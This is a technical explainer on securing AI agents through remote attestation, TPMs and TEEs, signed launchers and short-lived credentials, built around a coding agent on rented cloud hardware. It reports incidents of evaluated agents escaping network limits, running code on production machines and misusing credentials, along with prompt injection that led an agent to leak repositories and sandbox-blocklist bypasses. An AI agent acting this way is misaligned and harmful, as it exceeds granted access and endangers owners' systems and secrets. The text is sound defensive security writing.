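# Access control for AI agents by signed attestation and expiring credentials

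## What do these controls restrict, and against whom?

Organisations use technical access controls to decide what an AI agent may reach and on what conditions. In the scheme described here, the machine an agent runs on must prove what software it has started before the agent receives a key or a permission. The permission then expires after a stated time unless the machine proves this again. Both ideas come from ordinary computer security, and much of the difficulty is in working out how far they apply to software directed by a language model.

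An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that lets it call tools, run code and act on the results. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn input text into output text. The surrounding program, often called the harness, supplies the task and reads the output. When the output contains a tool call (a structured request, such as writing to a repository or querying a database), the harness passes it to other software to carry out. The result goes back into the model's input and the loop repeats. The agent also includes its credentials, the keys and tokens that outside services accept from it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, divides the same system by function into perception, planning, memory, action and coordination with other agents.

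The model has no permissions of its own. It produces text, which has effects only because the harness holds a credential that some tool accepts. The controls therefore apply to the harness, the tools and the underlying machine.

### Basic terms

A hash is a short string of fixed length computed from a file of any length. Changing one byte of the file produces an entirely different string, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Comparing two 32-byte hashes is therefore enough to check whether two copies of a very large file match. Engineers call a hash of code or configuration, taken before it runs, a measurement.

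A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder signed exactly those bytes. The check establishes only the file's origin, so a company's signature on a program is valid even if the program is faulty.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. Many agent deployments have weak authentication because they use bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, points out that such tokens and fixed API keys do not prove identity. An agent's identity can also mean several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes between the identity of the model, the configured agent with its prompt and tools, the running process, and the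 person or organisation it acts for. A credential for one of these does not necessarily verify the others. Attestation addresses the problem described in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), that an agent can present a correctly issued credential while running a compromised model on a machine that someone has tampered with.

Least privilege is the rule that each user or program should have only the permissions its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, treats strict adherence to this rule as critical for agents. Common practice falls far short of it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that coding agents inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, which may include an SSH key, a GitHub token and a cloud profile.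 It cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, 53% of which relied on static API keys or personal access tokens.

### The running example

A software company rents a virtual machine from a cloud provider and runs a coding agent on it to fix a bug. The agent needs write access to one repository and a Python interpreter to run the tests. It also needs its model, a 140 GB encrypted weight file (70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each). The company owns the code and the weights, and the provider owns the hardware. The company treats the machine as untrusted infrastructure, meaning that the design has to work even if the machine's owner or administrators are dishonest or the building is not secure.

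Write access to a repository is dangerous mainly because other people and machines run its code. In November 2026 an attacker with stolen GitHub credentials pushed a credential-stealing program into tens of thousands of repositories. In more than 1,800 of them the program ran and sent secrets back, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate describes a different risk, using a hypothetical patching agent with broad write access to company devices. An insider asks the agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs, and its permissions allow both.

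The Python interpreter is formally another tool, but it is much less restricted than the others. A program can open files, start other programs and make network connections, within any limits set by the operating system and the network. Suppose the company gives its agent no tool for deleting branches but leaves the repository token in a file that Python can read. The agent can then write a few lines of code that send the deletion request directly. Restricting named tools therefore does little unless the company also restricts the interpreter and keeps the token out of its reach.

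SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes two cases of unwanted execution from 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their network restrictions and ran code on 41 production machines at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. There they reached private repositories and more credentials. In the other case, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package during an evaluation, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One was a security vendor's scanner, which exposed credentials that the agent then used against the vendor's infrastructure.

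Theft of the weights, unlike the other two, is irreversible. The company can revert a bad commit and rebuild a compromised machine with some effort, but it cannot recall a copied file. A 2024 report from the research organisation RAND described weights as the "crown jewels" of an AI developer, because they embody its investment in data, algorithms and computing power. Whoever has them can run the model without the developer's filters and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The size of the weights offers little protection, since a connection of ten gigabits a second can transfer 140 GB in just under two minutes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that compression makes smuggling weights out of a data centre easier still.

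### The sequence in outline

We assume the rented machine is a confidential virtual machine, which runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a hardware-isolated area meant to stop the host's operating system and administrators from reading or altering its memory.

1. The machine starts, and the system records a measurement of each piece of software before it runs. A small trusted program, the signed launcher, starts the agent's harness only if an approved key has signed it.
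2. The machine sends a signed report of the measurements to a verifier, a service that compares them with approved values. This exchange is remote attestation.
3. If the values match, the relying parties (whoever grants or refuses access on the strength of the verifier's result) release what they control. The repository service issues a credential for the one repository, which it will refuse after, say, fifteen minutes. The company's key service hands over the key that decrypts the weights.
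4. The agent works on the bug. Software outside the model checks each tool call against the permissions granted before carrying it out.
5. Before the fifteen minutes are up, the machine attests again. If the measurements have changed, or the company has withdrawn its approval, the repository service issues no new credential and the agent's write access ends.

The last step works better for the repository than for the weights. A service can block the next write by refusing an old token. But refusing to renew a decryption key doesn't remove the key or decrypted weights already in the machine's memory. Something on the machine has to erase them, and the company needs reason to believe it will.

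### How agents differ from ordinary cloud services

A payroll program on a rented server also has credentials and needs protection from the server's owner, and most of the sequence above would work for it unchanged. The main difference is that a measurement reveals less about what an agent will do. Programmers write the payroll program's logic in advance, so checking a hash of its code largely establishes how it will behave. An agent's model chooses the next action based on the text it is given. Forough and colleagues describe the result as a control system that outsiders can manipulate through data. A malicious document, for example, can redirect the agent's tool calls without breaking any authentication.

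The coding agent's job includes reading bug reports, documentation and the source code of other people's packages, much of it written by strangers. In a 2025 incident that Ganesan lists, a malicious bug report in a public repository caused an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every repository its user could reach. With a token for a single repository, the agent would have been just as easy to manipulate but could have leaked far less.

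An agent chooses its actions at run time, so nobody can list them exactly beforehand. The same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so Otsuka and colleagues argue that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. NIST warns that agents may try several routes to a goal, and that even a tightly restricted agent may find and use forgotten credentials. Speed adds to the risk. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposed design from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock notes that an agent with a database connection and internet access can read a table and send it away before monitoring tuned to human behaviour has finished sampling. A single permission check at start-up is therefore a poor fit, and Silverlock's design authorises each action separately, taking into account what the agent has already read.

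Agents also hand work to other agents. When one ordinary service calls another, it can send a token that lists its exact permissions. But an agent typically describes the task in prose, which each agent in the chain may misread or alter. Forough and colleagues know of no standard mechanism for proving that the final action stayed within what the user first authorised. The usual remedy is to let permissions shrink but never grow at each step. If the coding agent starts a second agent to write tests, the second agent needs the interpreter but not the repository token.

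Sources disagree about how much of this requires new machinery. NIST regards the failures as old ones and existing identity standards as the right foundation, whereas Otsuka and colleagues hold that identity infrastructure for agents needs to be designed from first principles. NIST has the better case for the parts of the sequence that concern software and tokens, since short-lived and narrow credentials already exist and many deployments simply do not use them. Measurement can also cover somewhat more than ordinary code. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) attests an agent's model, approved tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and in its experiments this blocked every model substitution and prompt modification tested. The case for something new is stronger for the bug report, because it arrives after the measurement and no list of approved values can include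 it in advance.

### The adversaries

**A thief who copies a credential** has no access to the machine, and doesn't need it if the credential is a bearer token. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that an attacker obtained an API key from METR, an AI research organisation, and used it for about three weeks, consuming credits that METR valued at about $600,000. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes a faster theft, which Microsoft disclosed in November 2026. An attacking AI agent searched public code on GitHub, found a leaked secret, signed in with it, and was drawing data from a cloud key store five minutes after the search began. A one-hour expiry time would have cut the first theft short, but the second was fast enough to succeed with a secret that had an hour left.

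**An administrator with control of the host software** can read the memory of an ordinary virtual machine, copy its disk and replace the agent's harness with an altered one. In the example, this might be a rogue employee of the cloud provider or an intruder with that employee's password. Forough and colleagues treat the malicious infrastructure operator as the main adversary that TEEs are meant to stop. They also consider another customer's program running on the same hardware, which is a weaker attacker and is partly stopped by the same isolation.

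**An owner with physical access** can open the case and attach equipment to the memory or the processor. Designers often leave this attacker out. Forough and colleagues class invasive physical attacks as a residual risk, and Ganesan puts physical attacks on secure hardware out of scope. The cloud provider in the example could still carry out such an attack, so a guarantee that protects against its administrators may not protect against the provider itself.

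**A hijacked agent** runs approved software with valid credentials but follows an attacker's instructions. It passes every attestation and renews its credentials because the measured software has not changed. An agent that exceeds its task with no attacker involved poses much the same problem. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes extending attestation to behaviour by checking an agent's observed actions against constraints derived from its authorised job.

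One attack can combine these roles. METR's attacker first prompted an exposed agent into revealing the key, then used the stolen key.

| Part of the sequence | Adversary | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Signed launcher | Administrator | An altered harness does not start |
| Attestation before release | Administrator | A machine running unapproved software gets no credential or key |
| Isolated memory (TEE) | Administrator; physical owner in part | Host software cannot read tokens, keys or weights |
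| Expiring credential | Thief | A stolen copy soon stops working |
| Check on each tool call | Hijacked agent | Damage stays within the permissions for the task |
| Fresh attestation at renewal | Thief; administrator | A copied token cannot renew itself, and a changed machine loses access |

The controls in these rows depend on one another. Short-lived credentials don't stop an administrator who can read the machine's memory, because the administrator can take each new credential as it arrives. A launcher that checks signatures gives the company no assurance until the machine can prove remotely that it started that launcher.

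## How can a remote machine prove what code it is running?

The company in the running example cannot trust its rented machine's software to report what the machine is running, because altered software can give the expected answer. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay call this the "lying endpoint" problem in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, a 2024 specification for routers and switches. Remote attestation gets the answer from hardware instead. A chip keeps the measurements where later programs cannot erase them and signs them with a private key that the operating system cannot read.

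### Who takes part

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives names to the parties in this exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 9334 in January 2023.

| Role | In the running example | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The rented virtual machine and the chip beneath it | Evidence: signed measurements |
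| Endorser | The chip maker | A certificate for the chip's signing key |
| Reference value provider | The company, and the cloud provider for the firmware | Hashes of approved software |
| Verifier | A service on the company's own premises | A signed result, after checking the evidence |
| Relying party | The repository service and the company's key service | The decision to grant or refuse access |

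The firmware, the first program to run in the virtual machine, often comes from the cloud provider. A company that distrusts the provider must either build the firmware from source code it has inspected or accept the provider's own hash.

Evidence differs between kinds of chip and takes some skill to interpret. According to a 2026 draft listed in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to interpret it, which is why the verifier has a separate role. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways of passing on the verifier's result. In the "passport" model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to the relying party. In the "background-check" model, the machine sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model suits the repository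 service, an outside business, because it then only needs to recognise the verifier's signature. The background-check model suits the key service, which belongs to the company and can easily consult the verifier each time.

### Measured boot

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security chip that holds signing keys and a set of registers. Virtual machines often have a software version of it. Programs can read a boot register freely, but until the machine restarts they have only one way to change it, an operation called extending:

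`new = H(old || measurement)`

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two strings end to end. A program that extends the register supplies the measurement but cannot directly set the result. Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers* that no later program can remove a measurement, because the hash is one-way.

At start-up, each program measures the next one, extends the register with the result, and only then starts it. No earlier program can measure the first one, which Fedorkow and colleagues call the root of trust for measurement. If it records false measurements, the later values can't be trusted either. Manufacturers protect it by other means, such as storing it in memory that nobody can rewrite.

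The table shows two boots of the rented machine, using invented four-character hashes instead of real 64-character ones. Before the second boot, an administrator at the cloud provider altered the kernel (the core of the operating system) to copy secrets out.

| Component | Hash, approved boot | Register | Hash, altered boot | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 0000 | | 0000 |
| Firmware | 3a91 | 71be | 3a91 | 71be |
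| Boot loader | c07e | 0d45 | c07e | 0d45 |
| Kernel | 5d22 | e96a | 1f6c | a230 |
| Signed launcher | 88f4 | 4b17 | 88f4 | 9dc8 |
| Agent's harness | 26da | c3f5 | 26da | 07ab |

The launcher and harness have the same hashes in both boots, but the final values differ because each value depends on the one before. The boot loader recorded the altered kernel before that kernel ran. Once running, the altered kernel can record false hashes. For instance, it can start a malicious launcher but extend the register with 88f4, the approved launcher's hash. The register still ends at 07ab. To bring it to c3f5, the attacker would have to find an input that hashes to a chosen value, which nobody can do in practice with a sound 32-byte hash. The older TPM 1.2 uses SHA-1, for which researchers have constructed pairs of files with the same hash, so Fedorkow and colleagues recommend TPM 2.0 with SHA-256.

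A wrong final value shows that something changed but not what, so the machine also keeps a log of every component and its hash. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the register. The log needs no separate protection, because an edited log produces a different result. Real logs are much longer than the table. An Ubuntu machine in strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* recorded 136 events across several registers during one start-up. By convention, even-numbered registers mostly hold measurements of code, and odd-numbered ones hold measurements of the matching configuration. Configuration needs measuring because a single start-up option can switch off a security feature in an approved kernel.

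The early stages always run in the same order, so the company can compute one correct register value in advance. Later programs can start in any order, so the verifier has to go through the log and look up each program's hash separately.

### The challenge and the signed report

The machine now has c3f5 in its register and has to convince a verifier somewhere else.

1. The verifier picks a random number, called a nonce or challenge, and sends it to the machine. Here it is 7c19.
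2. The machine passes the challenge to the chip, which signs the register value and the challenge together. Engineers call the signed pair (c3f5, 7c19) a quote.
3. The machine returns the quote, the log and the certificate for the chip's signing key.
4. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, then confirms that the challenge is the one it sent and that the log reproduces c3f5. It compares the logged hashes with the approved values and rejects the evidence if the reply took too long.
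5. If every check succeeds, the verifier signs a result for the relying party.

The certificate is the last in a chain that starts with the chip maker. On AMD's server processors, for example, a root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the certificate for a key specific to one chip and its firmware version. The verifier already has the root public key and checks the signatures in order, starting from that key.

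This establishes that a genuine chip signed the quote, but not who owns the chip or where it is. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an office network, which should admit the firm's own laptops but not every healthy laptop of the same make. An attacker can buy the right processor, run the approved software on it, and tamper with the hardware in private. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that someone could also move a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device. To guard against this, the verifier can keep a list of the individual chips it accepts. Alternatively, an organisation can endorse the machines it controls, an approach *TEE Anchor* (2026) develops, so that a report from the same chip model in a machine outside its control is not enough. These measures also matter when an attacker has extracted a chip's key and can forge reports.

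The challenge prevents replay. Suppose the administrator saves the good report and restarts the machine the next day with the altered kernel. The verifier sends a new challenge, 2e84. The saved report fails because it contains the old challenge, 7c19, and changing that number would invalidate the signature. A new report also fails because the chip will sign 2e84 only together with the register's current value, 07ab, which reflects the altered kernel.

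A correct challenge proves that the chip signed the report recently, but the measurements in it may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues separate the two. The age of a measurement is

(time of the result − time the challenge was sent) + (time of the report − time of the measurement).

If the machine started 20 days ago and the exchange takes two seconds, the report is two seconds old and the kernel's hash is 20 days old. The verifier can time the exchange with its own clock, but it has to trust the machine for the age of the hash. Repeating the exchange at each credential renewal therefore produces a new signature, possibly over the same old boot measurements.

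Systems can also use timestamps to show that evidence is recent, but many TEEs have no internal clock and must rely on one the host controls. A third option is for a central service to send everyone the same changing identifier. This gives the verifier fewer numbers to track, but an attacker who delays the identifiers can make old evidence look new.

The result in step 5 also needs a time limit, because under the passport model the machine can store it and present it later, when the verifier might no longer approve the machine.

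### Binding the report to a connection

A fresh, genuine report can still come from the wrong machine. Suppose the administrator runs two machines, an altered one connected to the company and an untouched one beside it. The altered machine receives the challenge 2e84, forwards it to the untouched machine, and returns that machine's report to the company. Every check described so far succeeds, so the altered machine receives the repository token.

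Fedorkow and colleagues prevent this on routers by giving each device two certificates with the same serial number, one for its network connection and one for its quotes. A company renting virtual machines may not know in advance which physical machine it will get, so confidential computing systems usually bind the report to a key instead. Reports from Intel and AMD processors include a 64-byte field that software in the TEE can fill with any data, and the chip signs this field along with the measurements.

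The approved machine first generates a new key pair inside its protected memory. It hashes the challenge, 2e84, with the new public key, 6e03, puts the hash, H(2e84 || 6e03) = b91d, in the field, and requests a report. The verifier recomputes b91d from the challenge and the public key, and includes the public key in its result. The repository service then deals only with a party that can prove it holds the matching private key. An altered machine that relays this report does not have that private key, and if it offers its own public key, d5b8, the hash no longer matches.

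Much of the engineering concerns how to do this within TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes an earlier scheme, RA-TLS, that puts an Intel SGX report into an extension field of an ordinary X.509 certificate. Either side can then check the other's report while they agree on encryption keys. However, *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services* (2025) explains that existing certificate authorities do not issue such certificates, and that changing TLS itself instead shuts out older clients.

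TLSLatch, the system in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), avoids both problems by using a number that TLS already sends. In a full handshake, the server chooses a secret y for that connection and sends the public value Y = g^y. TLSLatch puts the following hash in the evidence:

b = H(Encode(server-role tag, group, Y))

The group is the mathematical setting the two sides have agreed on. The client computes b from the Y it received, so evidence for one connection is useless for another. The scheme attests only servers, but the coding agent is a client because it opens connections to the repository service. The company would therefore need something like RA-TLS, which can attest clients as well as servers.

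The strength of the binding depends on what goes into the field. *TEE Anchor* notes that designs that bind only a nonce are open to relay attacks. If the report also covers the server's certificate, an attacker needs either that certificate's private key or the key that signs reports to succeed.

The software that fills the field also has to check where the value came from. TLSLatch attests a value of Y only if it came from an active connection on the same virtual machine. Otherwise an outsider could submit a value and receive a signed report for it. Similarly, if the coding agent's Python interpreter can request reports, an attacker who manipulates the agent could obtain a signed report for the attacker's own key. The company therefore has to prevent the interpreter from accessing the reporting interface.

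### What each platform isolates and measures

A TPM protects its keys and registers but not the memory of the programs it reports on. An administrator could therefore read the repository token from memory after attestation succeeds. TEEs isolate that memory, but they differ in how much they isolate and in what their reports contain.

| Platform | What it isolates | What its report measures |
|---|---|---|
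| TPM | Its own keys and registers | Whatever the boot software puts into the registers |
| Intel SGX | Part of one program, called an enclave | The enclave's initial code and data, and the key that signed it |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The initial contents of the machine, plus four registers that software can extend |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The initial contents of the machine |
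| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine, called a realm | The initial contents of the realm, plus four registers that software can extend |
| NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | Memory and execution on the graphics processor (GPU) | The GPU's firmware and settings |

SGX encloses the least code, so the company has the least to trust. But an agent needs an operating system, a Python interpreter and many libraries, which are hard to fit into an enclave. Forough and colleagues consider TDX and SEV-SNP better suited to complete agent services, though the company must then trust everything inside the virtual machine.

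The initial contents of a virtual machine's memory are often only its firmware, which loads the kernel afterwards. On TDX and Arm CCA, the firmware can record the kernel in one of the extendable registers. SEV-SNP has no such registers, so either the firmware must check the kernel against a hash built into its own initial contents, or the virtual machine must include a software TPM. The software TPM must run inside the protected memory, because a provider could alter the registers of one running on the host.

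### Tying CPU and GPU reports together

The agent's harness runs on the CPU (the machine's main processor), and its model runs on GPUs. An H100 GPU usually has 80 GB of memory, so the model's 140 GB of weights need at least two. Each GPU produces its own report, signed with its own key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes several ways to extend protection to a GPU. In the first, the decryption key goes directly to the GPU's own TEE, and the CPU only passes along encrypted data. In the second, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the GPU. In the third, a GPU without a TEE is attached to the CPU's TEE. The coding agent's repository token and interpreter are on the CPU, so both processors need protection here, and the second design is the natural choice.

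Two valid reports do not show that the two processors belong to the same system. The administrator could send the company a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere while connecting the virtual machine to an altered one. Giving both processors the same challenge would not prevent this, because the administrator can forward it to the distant GPU.

Birkholz and colleagues describe a general structure for such cases, the composite device. Their example is a large router made of several modules, each of which produces its own evidence. One module, the lead attester, collects the evidence from the others and adds its own account of how they fit together. In the coding agent's machine, the launcher in the virtual machine can do this job:

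1. The launcher opens an encrypted session with the GPU. The GPU signs its part of the key exchange, so the launcher knows which device is at the other end.
2. It requests a GPU report over that session. The report's hash is a7d0.
3. It puts H(2e84 || 6e03 || a7d0) = 5f31 in the field of the CPU's report, combining the challenge, its own public key and the GPU report.
4. The verifier checks both reports and recomputes 5f31.

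The hash shows that the virtual machine had this GPU report when it requested its own, but not that the weights will go to that GPU. The company relies on the launcher's code for that, which should send weights only through the session that supplied the report. The launcher's hash, 88f4, is among the measurements, so the verifier can check whether the launcher is the version the company inspected. The launcher could also check the GPU report and refuse to continue if the report is wrong, so the outside verifier would not have to interpret it.

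With two GPUs, the launcher repeats the procedure for each. The GPUs also send confidential data to each other during computation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design does not cover this connection, so the company would have to secure it separately.

### A hash check without a separate signer

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* also checks what an agent is running, but no hardware backs the check. Nguyen and Husain simulated, in a single process, eight organisations whose agents call one another. When a request arrives, a monitor compares the agent's model, the module and function name of its web search tool, and a hash of its system prompt with the approved values. The check runs once, where the request enters, and does not cover agents the request reaches later.

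Nguyen and Husain state that these checks are "not signed reports", and argue that a signature would add nothing to the simulation because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurements. Omitting signatures is reasonable in an experiment on whether the comparisons catch unauthorised changes. The comparisons caught every model substitution and altered prompt, while without them 0% of the substitutions and 27% of the altered prompts were caught. But on the rented machine, an administrator who can replace the model can also edit the monitor so that it always reports a match. Comparing tools by name is even weaker, since altered code can keep its old name.

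Nguyen and Husain also released a software package, which they did not use in the experiments. The package does use signed reports, but the calling agent's own host produces them, so a compromised host can sign a false report. Nguyen and Husain suggest strengthening the design with TPMs or TEEs.

### What a valid report leaves open

If the rented machine passes every check, the verifier has established that approved software started on a genuine chip and that the key on the connection belongs to that software. The software may still have flaws. If someone discovers a serious bug in the approved kernel, its hash is still 5d22, and machines running it will pass until the company removes that value from its list. Fedorkow and colleagues leave it to the device's owner to decide whether a package is the right one. They also warn that insiders may tamper with the code or the build process before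 anyone signs the reference values, which is particularly hard to detect. The machine's report would then be accurate and match the signed values, even though the program is malicious.

A report also leaves out most of what happens after start-up. An attacker who exploits a bug in the running kernel can change its behaviour in memory without extending any register. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture measures programs that start later, but Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checking of memory to further research. Measuring later programs helps less with a coding agent than with an ordinary server, because the agent writes new scripts all day. The Python interpreter that runs them has a known hash, but nobody has approved hashes for the scripts themselves. If the verifier rejected every unknown script, the agent could not test its bug fix.

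The text a model reads is even further from what the report covers. The ATI experiments included a prompt injection test, which hid an instruction in notes for the agent to read. The agents resisted in 51% of trials with no defences and in 52% with all the blocking checks switched on, a difference Nguyen and Husain treat as noise. The outcome depended mainly on the model. Two models never resisted, and another resisted 93% of the time. If the coding agent read such a note on the rented machine, the register would still contain c3f5.

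## How does a signed launcher decide which code may run?

A signed launcher runs on the machine itself and refuses to start any program without a valid signature from an approved key. Attestation acts later and does not stop any program from running. In the earlier example, the altered kernel still ran, and the verifier could only refuse the machine its credentials.

A signed launcher also saves the company work. If the verifier accepted only exact hashes of the harness, someone would have to update its list for every release, which could be several times a week. With a launcher, the company signs each release, and the verifier needs only the hashes of the launcher and the software beneath it.

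### What the launcher checks

The company ships the harness with a manifest, a short signed statement of the program's name, version number and hash. The launcher contains the company's public key and the name and lowest version it may accept. When the rented machine starts, the launcher does the following:

1. It copies the harness into protected memory and hashes the copy.
2. It checks the manifest's signature against the approved key, and the manifest's hash against the one it has just computed.
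3. It checks the name and the version number.
4. It extends the register with the hash, so that the attestation report will cover it.
5. It starts the copy in memory. If any check has failed, it starts nothing.

The launcher has to run the same copy that it hashed. If it hashed the file on disk and then read the disk again to run it, an administrator could swap the file in between. This is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a similar flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Before version 1.0.111, code from an untrusted project could run before the user had answered the prompt about whether to trust it.

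The table shows how the launcher treats five programs when the lowest acceptable version is 42.

| Program offered | Signature | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, version 42 | Valid | Start |
| Harness, version 42, with one line changed | Does not match | Refuse |
| Harness, version 41, with a known flaw | Valid | Refuse: version too low |
| The company's debugging tool, version 42 | Valid | Refuse: wrong name |
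| A test script the agent wrote a minute ago | None | Refuse |

Many agent deployments list the commands an agent may not run, rather than the programs it may. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, in which a language model proposes ways around such lists and tries them in a sandbox. In tests of 1,709 lists from GitHub, 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A list of forbidden commands doesn't block a harmful one that its author forgot, whereas a legitimate program left off a list of approved programs doesn't start, and somebody soon notices.

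### Why the launcher is small and attested

A bug in the launcher can defeat every check that depends on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a mistake in how a launcher reads its input could let an attacker run arbitrary code inside the protected memory, and that every open port or unneeded library gives attackers another possible entry point. They advise starting from an empty system image and adding only the libraries the launcher needs. A short launcher is also easier for outsiders to inspect and rarely changes. The launcher should contain no secrets, because its image is normally unencrypted and anyone with a copy can reverse-engineer it.

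An administrator could install a launcher that skips the signature check, but its hash would differ from 88f4, so the verifier would reject the report. The verifier must also check that debugging is off, because a debugger can read protected memory even when all the code is correct.

The approved system image must also leave out remote login and any other way to start programs without the launcher. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that administrators of ordinary cloud AI services can usually log in with high privileges during an outage. With that kind of access to the rented machine, an administrator could bypass the launcher and start a program by hand.

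### Anthropic's trusted loader

On 18 June 2025, Anthropic described a launcher of this kind for the servers that run its language model, Claude. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), which accompanied the longer design paper with Pattern Labs, focuses on the inference server, which runs the model on accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). Most of that server's software changes often, and Anthropic wanted these changes not to affect security.

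The design therefore divides the server in two. A small trusted loader runs in its own virtual machine, which the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart) isolates from everything else. The remaining software is untrusted and can only send the loader requests. A user's prompt passes through the system as follows:

1. The prompt arrives encrypted. A separate API server decrypts it, converts it into the units the model reads, and encrypts it again.
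2. The untrusted part of the inference server passes the encrypted prompt to the loader.
3. The loader decrypts the prompt, sends it to the accelerator and runs the computation.
4. The loader encrypts the result before returning it.

The weights arrive encrypted as well. The loader decrypts them and never releases them.

The untrusted software uses the loader as if it were a chip that accepts programs and data, and Anthropic calls the loader a "virtual accelerator". It contains nothing specific to one model's architecture, so Anthropic can change the model without changing the loader. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's continuous integration server, which builds and tests code as engineers change it. The signature is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. If an intruder takes over the untrusted software and submits a program that copies the weights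 into its output, the loader rejects the program because it has no signature. The intruder could still drop or delay requests, because the design protects confidentiality but not availability.

Anthropic called the post "just a sketch of our research" and said it was too early to forecast specific designs or features. It also said it was working on an implementation for its own use. Possible later additions included a limit on how fast data can leave servers with decrypted weights, and a rule that the loader runs the model only with a signature from a safety classifier.

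The design requires three properties in the loader's environment: hardware-encrypted memory, disabled debugging, and proof of which code is running. Anthropic considered disabled debugging and proof of the running code achievable with a TPM and existing practice. Encrypted memory was harder, because methods for sharing it with an accelerator were not well established. In the meantime, Anthropic would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the physical data centre. The loader therefore guards against an intruder in the inference software, but an administrator who controls the hypervisor could still read the weights. To prevent that, the company in the running example would also need a TEE around the loader.

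Hardware has since closed part of this gap. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes systems that support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs and encrypt the links between them, which is enough for the two GPUs in the example. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* by the newsletter writer elsiejang1.

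The closest thing to news that the 2025 loader has been deployed came on 2 December 2026. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic will let businesses run Claude in their own data centres for the first time, on equipment that Amazon installs and manages. Amazon says its Nitro v7 hardware keeps Amazon's own operators out. UA.News' *AWS to enable Claude in customer data centers*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says this hardware was one reason Anthropic agreed to the arrangement. Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) adds that, according to Amazon, the system meets security requirements set by Anthropic. Since Amazon credits its own technology for the isolation, the announcement is not evidence that the 2025 loader is in use.

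Anthropic has also worked on a way to check a server's output without trusting its software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) takes about 17 seconds to check, and producing proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Such a proof would expose a substituted model but would not stop a malicious program from copying the weights, so it does not replace a launcher.

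### Stolen keys and compromised build servers

A thief who obtains the company's private signing key can sign a malicious harness, and the launcher will start it because the signature is valid and does not show that the key was stolen. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) makes the same point about keys extracted from secure chips.

One defence is to require several signatures. The launcher could contain three public keys, belonging to three engineers, and insist on valid signatures from any two. If an attacker had an independent 1% chance of stealing each key, the chance of stealing at least two would be

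3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

The calculation doesn't hold if all three keys are on one server, because a single break-in then exposes all of them. Anthropic's design, as described, has a similar weakness. Several engineers review the code, but the loader checks only the build server's signature, so an attacker who controls that server can sign code that nobody has reviewed. If the launcher checked the reviewers' own signatures, controlling the build server would no longer be enough, but there would be more keys to manage.

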